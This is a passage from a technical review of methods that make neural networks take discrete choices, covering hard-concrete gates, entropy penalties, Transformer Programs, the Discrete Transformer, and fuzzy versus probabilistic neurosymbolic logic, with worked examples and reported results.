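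Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, made this penalty trainable by multiplying each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1. Their hard-concrete gate starts from the two-option version of Gumbel-softmax, where the difference between the two Gumbel noises reduces to a single term in u, a random number between 0 and 1:

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

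z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts log α, which acts as the gate's logit, and β is the temperature. An ordinary Gumbel-softmax sample never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the second line stretches s to a slightly wider range, from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

The probability that a gate is not closed then has a simple formula, and adding it up over all the gates gives the expected number of open ones:

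expected open gates = Σ_j sigmoid(log α_j − β log(−γ/ζ))

This sum has a gradient, so λ times the sum can replace the count in the loss. With the paper's setting of β = 2/3, a gate with log α = 0 adds 0.83 to the sum. It is fully closed in 17% of draws, fully open in another 17%, and partly open in the rest.

Hard-concrete gates can stay partly open in the finished network. After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and set each gate to sigmoid(log α) × 1.2 − 0.1, again cut off at 0 and 1. Any gate with log α between about −2.4 and 2.4 then stays partly open, and at log α = 0 it is half open. Partly open gates are fine for compressing a network, which was their aim. On handwritten digits, they cut a network's inputs from 784 to 219 and its first hidden layer from 300 units to 214, with a test error of 1.4%. A symbolic program, however, needs a definite yes or no for each choice.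 Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, therefore open a gate fully if its probability of being open exceeds one half and close it otherwise.

Gates can lock in too. If p is the probability that a gate is open, the penalty's slope with respect to log α is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero near 0 and 1, so the penalty acts mainly on undecided gates. A gate with p = 0.01 is also closed 99% of the time during training, and while closed it gets no gradient from the task loss, so it seldom reopens. Bagrow and Bongard therefore train for a warm-up period (500 passes through the data in their real-world tests) before they turn the penalty on.

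### From penalties to rules and formulas

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) uses an entropy penalty to extract logical rules. The network predicts a class from concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. For each class, it sums the absolute values of the weights leaving each concept and passes the totals through a softmax, which gives each concept a share of importance. The penalty is the entropy of these shares. Because this softmax has no random noise, lowering its temperature concentrates the shares on fewer concepts.

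The network then divides each concept's share by the largest share and multiplies the concept by the result, so two equally important concepts can both keep their full values. This matters for a rule such as "one or the other but not both". After training, the method keeps the concepts whose rescaled share is at least 0.5 and rounds their values to true or false. It lists the combinations of these values for which the network predicts the class, and joins them into a formula with "and", "or" and "not".

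On photographs of 200 bird species, this network reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary neural network and 81.6% for decision trees of limited height. Its rules averaged 3.7 terms, compared with 45.9 for the trees' rules. The rules agreed with the network's predictions over 90% of the time on three of the four datasets, but only 79% on the fourth, which involved predicting survival in intensive care.

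A penalty can make choices repeatable within one trained network, but the rules can still change from one training run to the next. Barbiero and colleagues trained each network five times on different parts of the data and measured how often the same concepts reappeared in the rules. The score was 100% for telling odd digits from even ones, but 46% for classifying democracies, 36% for classifying birds and 29% for the intensive-care task.

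Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) use similar penalties in the search for formulas. Each connection in a KAN has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and people can inspect the curve and try to replace it with a function such as sin x. *KAN* (2024) reports that an L1 penalty was not enough to make these networks sparse, and adds an entropy penalty. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives the full calculation, which divides each curve's average size by the layer's total and takes the entropy of the resulting shares.

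Four curves of size 1 and a single curve of size 4 have the same L1 penalty, 4, but their entropies are 1.39 and 0, so only the entropy penalty favors the single curve. After training with both penalties, the user prunes the network and fits formulas to the remaining curves. *KAN-SR* (2025) computes the entropy along both the rows and the columns of a table of curve sizes, so that each part of the network concentrates on a few inputs.

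Even when entropy over the connections is low, the remaining curves may not have simple formulas. When Bagrow and Bongard trained an ordinary KAN on sin(x)/x, it fitted the data accurately, but none of its active curves came close to a short formula. In their own version, each connection has a set of known functions and a flexible curve, each with its own hard-concrete gate. Every active curve in that version matched a short formula.

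Symbolic-KAN combines most of these techniques. Each connection computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and Gumbel-softmax selects a function to apply to that sum from a library that includes x, x², sine and cosine. Each unit then keeps one of its connections. Faroughi and colleagues lower the temperature as the entropy penalty grows. They then harden every soft choice to its top option and retrain the remaining parameters, which repairs some of the damage from hardening.

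In their formulas, the entropy penalty applies to the Gumbel-softmax samples, not to the underlying probabilities. At a low temperature, the entropy of a sample falls almost to zero even if the logits are tied, as the table above shows. Low sample entropy late in training is therefore weak evidence that the choices have become repeatable.

Symbolic-KAN can also put a gate between 0 and 1 on each unit and charge for the sum of the gates. Faroughi and colleagues warn that this may remove units that are needed together, and offer a budget instead:

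penalty = (average gate − ρ)²

where ρ is the target share of open units. This protects against removing too much but does nothing to make the gates decisive. If ρ is 0.5, a layer with every gate half open meets the budget as well as a layer with half its gates fully open.

On the function x², Symbolic-KAN removed two of its four units and kept one x followed by one x², with an error of about 0.001%. Its choices were less consistent on a reaction-diffusion equation, which models how a substance spreads and reacts. The solution was sin³(6x). On the interval from −2 to 2, the first layer chose cosine once, the exponential twice and x² three times. On the interval from −4 to 4, it chose sine three times, x twice and cosine once. The errors were small in both cases, 0.06% and 0.9%, so quite different sets of functions can fit the same solution. Faroughi and colleagues switched off the unit gates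 in all their differential-equation tests, so the evidence for the pruning penalty comes only from simple functions.

### What controlled comparisons show

Symbolic-KAN was more accurate than two networks without symbolic choices on most of these problems, but the networks differ in too many ways for us to attribute this to the entropy penalty. A better test changes only the penalty, as Barbiero and colleagues did when they compared L1 with entropy on a toy problem whose answer depended on two of four inputs. L1 left one irrelevant input with an importance of 0.99 out of 1, while the entropy penalty reduced the importance of both irrelevant inputs to near zero. Both penalties had a weight of 0.0001, but they are on different scales, so a stronger L1 penalty might have worked as well.

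Their test on the democracy data is weaker evidence for the entropy penalty. They raised its weight a thousandfold, from 0.000001 to 0.001, at three temperatures. Accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9%, and the rules averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 terms with no consistent trend. At these strengths, the short rules may come more from the softmax over concepts and the 0.5 cutoff than from the penalty.

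The pruning penalty has clearer effects. Bagrow and Bongard varied only its weight, λ in the notation above, for two chaotic systems, the Ikeda map from optics and a three-species food chain. The table gives medians over ten training runs.

| System | Penalty weight | Parameters kept | Error one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikeda map | 0 | 652.5 | 0.0047 |
| Ikeda map | 1 | 287.5 | 0.0032 |
| Ikeda map | 3 | 186 | 0.0052 |
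| Food chain | 0 | 288.5 | 0.00005 |
| Food chain | 0.1 | 177.5 | 0.00009 |
| Food chain | 1 | 87.5 | 0.00027 |

A moderate penalty improved the model of the Ikeda map, but a stronger one undid the gain. For the food chain, every increase in the penalty made the predictions worse. At a penalty weight of 1, the median model had also lost the real system's chaotic behaviour, in which small differences between starting points grow over time. The best penalty strength therefore depends on the problem, and a model can predict the next step with little error but still get the system's overall behaviour wrong.

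Bagrow and Bongard's method has no entropy penalty, but its gates still became nearly deterministic. On four real-world datasets, the total entropy of the gates rose briefly when the pruning penalty was turned on, then fell. A pruning penalty and the task loss can therefore be enough to settle many yes-or-no choices. It is less clear that they are enough for a choice among several useful functions, where keeping more than one may help the network.

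Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, tried an entropy penalty on a kind of Transformer whose choices can be exported as Python code. The task was to add numbers, and the score is the share of output tokens that were correct. They trained five networks with the penalty and five without, using the same five random seeds, which set the random starting point. The table lists the seeds by their score without the penalty, from lowest to highest.

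| Seed | Without penalty | With the entropy recipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47389 | 89.48% | 93.32% | +3.84 |
| 13877 | 90.23% | 91.79% | +1.56 |
| 56543 | 91.36% | 90.34% | −1.02 |
| 27983 | 92.76% | 96.98% | +4.22 |
| 51229 | 94.22% | 92.71% | −1.51 |
| Mean | 91.61% | 93.03% | +1.42 |

Lee and colleagues point out that the recipe helped the two weakest seeds and hurt the strongest. But the largest gain went to the second-strongest seed, which doesn't fit a penalty that helps networks with undecided choices and disturbs good ones. With only five seeds, the mean gain of 1.42 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be chance. The entropy recipe also trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 250 and requested more training examples, so the improvement cannot be credited to the penalty alone, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

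## The view that a network with hard choices is a symbolic program

Some researchers argue that a network can literally be a symbolic program, as long as every choice inside it ends up hard. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) make the best-known case in *Learning Transformer Programs*, where they train Transformers to be "mechanistically interpretable by design". If each part of a network reads only a few variables, every variable has a name and a finite list of values, and the same values always produce the same output, then anyone can write each part as a table or a series of if-statements, and the whole network as these statements in order. Friedman and colleagues call the resulting Python program "functionally identical" to the Transformer.

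Researchers usually explain a network by inspecting its internal activity after training and proposing an account of what it does, but that account can be wrong. A correct conversion into code avoids this risk because it follows from how the network is built. Lee and colleagues call this "interpretability by construction". On this view, the conversion is enough to show that the reasoning is symbolic. The Python program applies explicit rules to discrete tokens and the network goes through the same steps, so if the program reasons with symbols, the network does too.

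The idea comes from RASP, a small programming language introduced in 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a Transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written RASP program into the weights of a working Transformer. Friedman and colleagues do the reverse, finding the weights by gradient descent and then using a converter to turn them into code.

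### How a Transformer Program works

An ordinary Transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in its input. Attention heads move information between positions, and feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position. Both add their results to that position's vector, where the results overlap and become hard to tell apart.

A Transformer Program instead stores every result in its own block of the vector. The vector starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each attention head or feed-forward layer appends a new one. A variable with k possible values is stored as a one-hot block of k numbers.

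Each attention head uses a one-hot gate to select each of its three variables (the query, the key and the value) from those available so far. The head's matching rule is a table that maps each query value to one key value. The head finds the closest position with that key value and copies the value variable from there. If no position matches, it copies from the first position, which holds a start marker.

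Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to give the number that followed that letter earlier. For b3c4a3c, the answer is 4. A two-layer program with one attention head per layer got every test example right.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
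| Output of head 1 | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

Head 1 copies the token from the previous position. At position 7, head 2 reads the current token, c, and looks for a position where head 1 wrote c. It finds position 4 and copies the token there, which is 4. This is head 2's matching rule, with clearer variable names and without the branch for numbers:

```
def head_2_matches(token, previous_token):
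    if token == "a": return previous_token == "a"
    if token == "b": return previous_token == "b"
    if token == "c": return previous_token == "c"
    if token == "d": return previous_token == "d"
```

A person would have written "token == previous_token", which works for any letter. Training produced a separate case for each of the four letters, so a fifth letter would need another line. Both versions are discrete code, but only the person's version has a variable that can take any value. Head 1's rule is also a list of cases, and at the last position it copies the start marker instead of the previous token. This does no harm because no later position uses the result, but the exception would be hard to notice in an ordinary network.

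Feed-forward layers become lookup tables. Each table reads two variables and outputs one, so if each input has k possible values, the table has k² rows. In a program that checks brackets, one table reads the current token and the previous one, and outputs 13 if an opening bracket is followed directly by a closing bracket of the wrong type. A head in the next layer then searches for positions with the value 13. Some heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one. The counts are whole numbers in a known range, so the tables that read them are finite.

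The last step is less like a rule. Every variable adds a learned amount to the score of each possible answer, and the output is the answer with the highest total. These amounts are real numbers, which the Python program loads from a file.

Even the toy task has too many possible programs to try one by one. Every variable has 10 values, so each matching rule can take 10¹⁰ forms. Head 1 also makes three selections from two variables, and head 2 makes three from three, for a total of about 2 × 10²² programs. Friedman and colleagues therefore train logits for each gate and for each row of each matching rule. At every step, Gumbel-softmax draws a softened program from these logits and also softens the choice of which position to copy from. The temperature falls from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data. After training, the converter takes the top option for every choice, writes the Python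 code, merges cases with the same result and removes branches that can never run.

### The first results and the doubts about them

The main tests were seven small problems from the paper that introduced RASP. Inputs had up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket problems. The table gives the share of output tokens that the best program got right, and the program's length after automatic shortening.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code |
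|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79% | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100% | 160 |
| Count the tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.30% | 892 |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.09% | 733 |

Transformer Programs also worked on ordinary text. The best one had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 76.1 at labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, compared with 70.5 for a standard Transformer. Part of the code could be read as a sensible rule that a word is more likely to be labelled a place if it follows a preposition such as "at".

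Friedman and colleagues reported that standard Transformers did better on most of the seven problems. With 16 symbols and 16 positions, the largest gap exceeded 50 percentage points. The learned programs were also longer than necessary. Sorting and reversing each require only two layers with one head, but the best learned programs used three layers with eight heads.

Some of the code consisted of rough heuristics. In one sorting program, an attention head checked for a 1 when filling the first two places and for a 4 when filling the next four. If it found a 1, it raised the score for putting a 1 in the first two places. Many such heuristics together sort most short lists correctly, but they don't amount to a sorting algorithm. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading a complex program as a collection of separate features "rather than a single interpretable algorithm", and they admit that learned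 programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

Friedman and colleagues blamed training more than the architecture, and tested this on the task of reversing a sequence, with 16 symbols and 16 positions. A short program solves the task at any length. In it, one attention head finds the end of the input, a lookup table subtracts the current position from the length, and a second head copies the token from the resulting position. They set parts of this solution by hand and trained the rest three times.

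| Left to training | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| The table's contents and the final scores | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| The same, plus which variables the table reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| The same as in the second row, plus which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

The architecture can represent the correct program. But leaving just three more selections to training, the ones that determine what the second head reads, gave a result no better than leaving everything to training.

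### Adaptive Transformer Programs

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve both training and readability. As the temperature falls, their method moves gradually from Gumbel-softmax to a version that uses sparsemax. Sparsemax replaces the scores with the closest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, and can give an option a weight of exactly zero. In the earlier arithmetic example, where softmax at temperature 1 gave 0.58, 0.37 and 0.05, sparsemax gives about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. When the top score leads the next by at least the temperature, sparsemax returns an exact one-hot vector, but its slope is then zero, so that draw does not train the choice.

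On frequency ranking, the full method raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.8% and shortened the program from 1,334 lines to 894. The new sampling method alone shortened the program to 920 lines but lowered accuracy to 73.6%. On question classification, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, and accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%.

The largest reported gain in accuracy is less convincing. On the task of counting equally frequent tokens, Lai-Dang and colleagues got 91.8%, versus 66.8% for the original method. But the 66.8% comes from their own run of that method, and Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% on it. When Lee and colleagues implemented the new method, it did worse than the original on frequency ranking.

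One of the changes also weakens the argument from construction. The new attention mixes a matching rule with a graded score, in proportions set by a learned gate between 0 and 1. If the gate remains partly open after training, code that contains only the matching rules no longer computes the same function as the network.

### The Discrete Transformer

The variables in a Transformer Program are categories or counts. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, wanted programs that do arithmetic, so each variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another. All calculation happens in small networks that normally read two numbers and output one, and in a final weighted sum. The network selects its inputs with the same mixture of Gumbel-softmax and sparsemax, as the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1. Halfway through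 training, the temperature is 1 and sparsemax already makes up 91% of the mixture.

The conversion into code then has three stages:

- **Naming the attention heads.** The method records where each head looks on validation data and tests two hypotheses. A head may always look a fixed number of positions back, or it may pick the largest or smallest number among the most recent ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, heads that fit neither pattern had no effect on the extracted programs.
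- **Naming the arithmetic.** For each small network, the method collects inputs and outputs and searches for a short formula that fits them, a technique called symbolic regression.
- **Assembling the program.** Starting from the final sum, the method drops variables with small weights and replaces each remaining one with its definition, until only the original inputs are left.

One task was to output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they match. One head learned to fetch the previous bit, and one small network learned a product. Multiplying out the extracted code, with its coefficients rounded to two decimals, gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, where x and y are the two bits. Zhang and colleagues simplify this to x + y − 2xy, which is exact for all four combinations of bits.

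They compared their method with MIPS, a 2024 method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, using the results published for MIPS.

| Type of task | Number | MIPS fully correct | Discrete Transformer fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, whole numbers | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-linear, whole numbers | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Continuous values | 5 | Not applicable | Small errors on all five |

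The Discrete Transformer is therefore about as good as MIPS on whole numbers, and has the advantage of also handling continuous values. Two of its four failures were close, at 98% for balanced brackets and 99% for binary addition. It scored 67% on dividing binary numbers by three and 2% on simulating a magnetic force. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to problems that suit the method.

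The extracted code also shows that a solution may work only for the sequence length used in training. The program for a running total adds the latest total to the number nine positions back. This works because every training sequence had 10 inputs, followed by the 10 totals. With 12 inputs, the next number to add would be 11 positions back, so the program would add the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked when the program takes shape. At each stage of training, they measured the discretisation gap and how many selections already had their final top option. The ordinary loss fell first. The gap closed somewhat later, as the selections settled, and the delay was clearest on harder tasks such as simulating a spring. The network therefore learned the function with blended choices before it acquired a discrete structure, an order that the annealing schedule itself encourages.

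A network can also learn different programs for the same function. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks that do arithmetic, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. When the network had more parts than it needed, it produced redundant code. An L1 penalty on the final weights shortened three such programs from 78 lines to 22, from 85 to 42, and from 96 to 34.

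### What the argument assumes

The argument requires that converting the network into a program preserve its behaviour. In a Transformer Program, translating the hardened network into Python preserves behaviour exactly, but hardening the network can change it. Lee and colleagues found a case in which the soft network added numbers correctly 90.5% of the time, while the program extracted from it did so 14.2% of the time.

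The Discrete Transformer's translation into code is also inexact. Its formulas are fitted to data, its attention patterns depend on thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the code approximates the network "with high fidelity". They say they aim to recover an abstract program, rather than perform the "faithful forward decompilation" of Transformer Programs. Their code is therefore partly an interpretation of the network, although a good one on most of their tasks.

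A defender can reply that the match doesn't matter if people use the extracted program instead of the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this. It trains a recurrent network to act in a simulated environment, trains a second network with a small discrete memory to imitate it, and converts the second network into a controller. A model checker, a tool that analyses every reachable state, can then calculate the controller's expected performance exactly, which is generally infeasible for the recurrent network. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, a controller with three memory states performed worse than the original network, with a guaranteed score of 0.58 compared with an estimated 0.61.

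The argument also depends on the code having informative names. A converter can name a variable after the part that produced it, such as "output of head 1", but not after what it means. In the bracket program, someone has to inspect the table to learn that 13 marks a mismatch. The names people assign can be wrong even when the code copies the network exactly. In the program for labelling names, for example, the group of words that includes "at" and "In" also contains "Saturday" and "match", so calling it "prepositions" would be only partly right.

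Finally, the program has to be small enough to follow. Any function with finitely many possible inputs can be written as an enormous list of cases, so a network's reasoning isn't symbolic just because the network can be converted into code. Lee and colleagues examined two learned programs of over 2,000 lines each and could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, show that being able to convert a network into a program proves little about whether the network is symbolic. They prove that an ordinary GPT-2-type Transformer, with soft attention throughout, can be rewritten exactly as a program in a variant of RASP, assuming that layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation. The program has a variable for every path that information can take through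 the network, so each layer with H heads multiplies the number of variables by about H + 1. The program for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have roughly 50 trillion variables.

Huang and colleagues then pruned such programs for small Transformers, and counted a result as faithful if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. They often obtained short, readable programs from networks that also worked on inputs longer than their training inputs, but not from networks that failed on them. None of these networks were trained with hard choices, so a network can acquire a short program without them.

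## The view that symbolic reasoning should be computed exactly, not relaxed

A Transformer Program follows discrete rules after training, but during training it runs on blends of rules. Some researchers in neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logic, object to the blends because they hold that a relaxed rule is a different function from the rule itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, complain that when reasoning is made differentiable, "the precise logical meaning of the knowledge is often lost". They propose instead to write the rules down and apply them exactly. The network learns only to recognise what is in the input, assigning a probability to each possible reading of it.

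### How logic is relaxed

Classical logic gives every statement the value 0 (false) or 1 (true). Fuzzy logic also allows values in between, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe in *Logic Tensor Networks*, use fuzzy logic to turn rules into a training loss. A neural network gives each basic statement, such as "this bird is a raven", a truth value, and these formulas combine the values:

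not a = 1 − a

a and b = ab

a or b = a + b − ab

if a then b = 1 − a + ab

For values of 0 and 1, the formulas reproduce the classical truth tables. A statement about all the members of a group gets a smoothed minimum of their n values:

for all = 1 − ((1/n) Σ_i (1 − a_i)^p)^(1/p)

If three birds have the values 1, 1 and 0.4, the result is 0.8 for p = 1 and 0.65 for p = 2, and it approaches the lowest value, 0.4, as p grows. Training then adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible. The method is still used, for example on loan application records in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026).

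Differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP) learns rules from examples, whereas a Logic Tensor Network uses rules that people supply. Evans and Grefenstette introduced ∂ILP in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). Someone first writes a template that limits the form of the rules, and the system lists every rule that fits. It defines each new concept by a pair of rules, so it gives every possible pair a logit and computes the pairs' weights with a plain softmax. At each inference step, it applies all the pairs to the known facts and mixes their conclusions by weight. After training, it keeps the rules whose weight is above 0.1.

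∂ILP learned from the even and odd numbers up to 10 that 0 is even, and that a number is even if it is two more than an even number. It had to define "two more than" itself. Training succeeded from every random initialisation when the task was to recognise loops in a network of points, but from only 30% of them when the task was to find the rule for multiples of 5, even when the system was given rules it had learned for multiples of 3.

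### Why a relaxed rule is a different rule

The usual objection starts from a contradiction, "A and not A". Suppose the network gives A the value 0.5, so "not A" also has the value 0.5. The table compares the values that three common versions of fuzzy logic give the contradiction with its exact probability.

| Statement | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
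| A and not A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A and A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The product version multiplies the two values, the minimum version takes the lower one, and the Łukasiewicz version adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. Each gets at least one row wrong, and so would any other formula, because a fuzzy "and" receives only the two values. These are 0.5 and 0.5 in both rows, so it must return the same answer for both. The correct probabilities differ because they depend on how the two statements are related, which can't be determined from the two values alone.

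This affects training. "A or not A" is true for every input, so training on it should not change the network. But its product value is 1 − a + a², where a is the value of A, and this has a slope of 2a − 1. Training on the rule therefore pushes a towards 1 if it is 0.7 and towards 0 if it is 0.3, so the rule acts like an unintended entropy penalty.

Two wordings of a rule can also score differently even though they are equivalent in classical logic. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects, which could be birds. They are black to degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and only the second and third are ravens. Averaging "if it is a raven, it is black" over all three birds gives 0.833, because the rule is automatically true of the first bird, which is not a raven. Averaging "it is black" over the ravens alone gives 0.75. With 98 other birds and the same two ravens, the first wording would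 score 0.995 and the second would still score 0.75.

Designers mostly choose among fuzzy logics by their gradients. The minimum, one fuzzy version of "and", passes a gradient only to the lower of its two inputs, and the Łukasiewicz version passes none when the inputs sum to less than 1. The product version did best when Evans and Grefenstette compared all three on 20 tasks. In the tests in van Krieken's doctoral thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), the best results came from mixing operators from different logics, which gives up many logical equivalences. According to Dhayalkar's *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, it is an open problem to prove that satisfying the relaxed rules leads to satisfying the discrete ones.

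∂ILP has a similar defect before its weights settle. Suppose q is certainly true, and the system gives a weight of 0.5 to the rule "p if q" and the rest to rules that don't involve p. The first step of inference gives p the value 0.5. The second step derives p again from the same evidence and combines the two results with the formula for "or", which gives 0.75. A third step gives 0.875. If there is a 50% chance that the rule is correct, the probability of p should stay at 0.5 however often the system applies the rule. The error disappears when the weight reaches 0 or 1, and Evans and Grefenstette report that the weights do reach these values on error-free data unless training gets stuck. The objection therefore applies to ∂ILP's training signal much more than to the rules it finally learns.

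### Summing over possible worlds

Probabilistic logic avoids these errors by applying rules only to statements that are entirely true or entirely false. It considers every possible world, meaning every assignment of true or false to the basic facts. It applies the rules in each world using ordinary logic, then adds up the probabilities of the worlds where the conclusion holds.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. If the alarm goes off, Mary calls if she hears it (0.5), and John calls if he hears it (0.4). Mary calls in these worlds, whether or not John hears the alarm:

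| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burglary only, Mary hears | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Earthquake only, Mary hears | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| Both, Mary hears | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Total | 0.14 |

Product fuzzy logic also gives 0.14 for Mary calling. Van Krieken's thesis states that, in general, the two methods agree if no basic fact appears more than once in the formula. But they give different values for Mary and John both calling. The alarm has probability 0.28, so the exact probability is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056. Fuzzy logic multiplies Mary's 0.14 by John's 0.112 and gets 0.016, because it counts the alarm's probability twice.

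DeepProbLog, a programming language, lets a neural network supply the probabilities of the basic facts. In its best-known test, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label is only their sum. The program contains the rule for addition, so the network has to learn only to read digits. Suppose the sum is 3, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
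| First image | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Four worlds give the right sum, 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, and their probabilities add up to

0.01 + 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.46

The loss is −log 0.46. Given that the sum is 3, the probability that the first image shows a 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.42/0.46, or 0.91, and gradient descent moves the network's prediction in that direction. This training requires no labels for the individual digits. To add longer numbers, the program in *DeepProbLog* (2018) needs only an extra rule that multiplies by ten and adds the next digit, and the network needs no further training.

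Xu and colleagues apply the same sum to constraints on a network's output. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the constraint, if each part of the output is drawn independently:

loss = −log Σ_w Π_i P(w_i)

where w runs over the worlds that satisfy the constraint and P(w_i) is the probability that the network gives to the i-th fact having the value it has in w. Two equivalent constraints always have the same loss, and a constraint that is true in every world has a loss of 0 and no gradient.

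The simplest constraint is that exactly one option is true. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 the loss is 0.54, and for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.04, so this loss also pushes a choice towards one-hot. Xu and colleagues compared the semantic loss with an entropy penalty on handwritten digits when only 100 training images had labels. Accuracy was 78.5% without either, 96.3% with the entropy penalty and 98.4% with the semantic loss. The gain over the entropy penalty is small, but the semantic loss also works for constraints with more structure, such as the requirement that a set of roads form a path.

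### Van Krieken's case for probability

Van Krieken's thesis covers both fuzzy and probabilistic methods and concludes that probability is the more principled basis, partly because of what the numbers mean. Fuzzy logic was made for vague concepts such as "tall", and a man of medium height may be half tall. But when a network outputs 0.5 for "this digit is a 5", the number expresses uncertainty about a digit that either is a 5 or isn't. Van Krieken calls it misguided to combine such numbers with fuzzy operators, because the result is no longer a probability.

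Relaxation also causes problems for programs that branch. An if-statement normally runs one branch or the other, but a relaxed condition can fall between true and false, hence the thesis's question, "what does if (0.5) mean?" A relaxed program has to run both branches and blend the results, which wastes computation and adds a bias that grows with the size of the problem. A probabilistic method can draw a discrete value, run one branch and still get an unbiased gradient, for instance with REINFORCE.

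This second argument applies to the soft version of Gumbel-softmax but much less to the straight-through version, which relaxes only the gradient.

### The cost of exactness

The number of worlds doubles with every true-or-false fact. Two four-digit numbers, given as eight images, have 100 million possible readings. Addition can be done column by column, which takes far fewer steps, but not every set of rules has such a shortcut. The general problem, weighted model counting, is #P-complete, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

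Researchers reduce the amount of computation in several ways. Some compile the rules into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that reuses intermediate results. This is still exact, but the circuit can be enormous. Others add up only the few most probable proofs of the answer, which van Krieken reports can significantly reduce performance. Others sample worlds at random. Van Krieken's method, A-NeSI, trains a second neural network to predict the result of the sum.

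A-NeSI was tested on finding the lowest-weight path across a map from an image. It handled 30 by 30 grids, which an exact competitor could not. On these grids, A-NeSI combined with REINFORCE reached 93.3% to 98.5% accuracy in six of ten runs, but the other four stayed around 25%. At this size, the supposedly exact approach therefore has the same problems with biased and noisy gradients as Gumbel-softmax.

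Most systems also save computation by assuming that the symbols are independent given the input, so the network predicts one probability per fact instead of one per world. This assumption was still standard when *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) listed DeepProbLog and two similar languages, NeurASP and Scallop, among the systems that make it.

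### The dispute over independence

An earlier paper by the same group, *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), argues that this assumption does real damage. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. Suppose the camera shows that one lamp is on but not which. The right belief is 50% "only red" and 50% "only green". A network that gives each lamp an independent probability of 0.5 also gives a 25% probability to both being on, which breaks the rule. The probability of obeying the rule is

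1 − P(red) × P(green)

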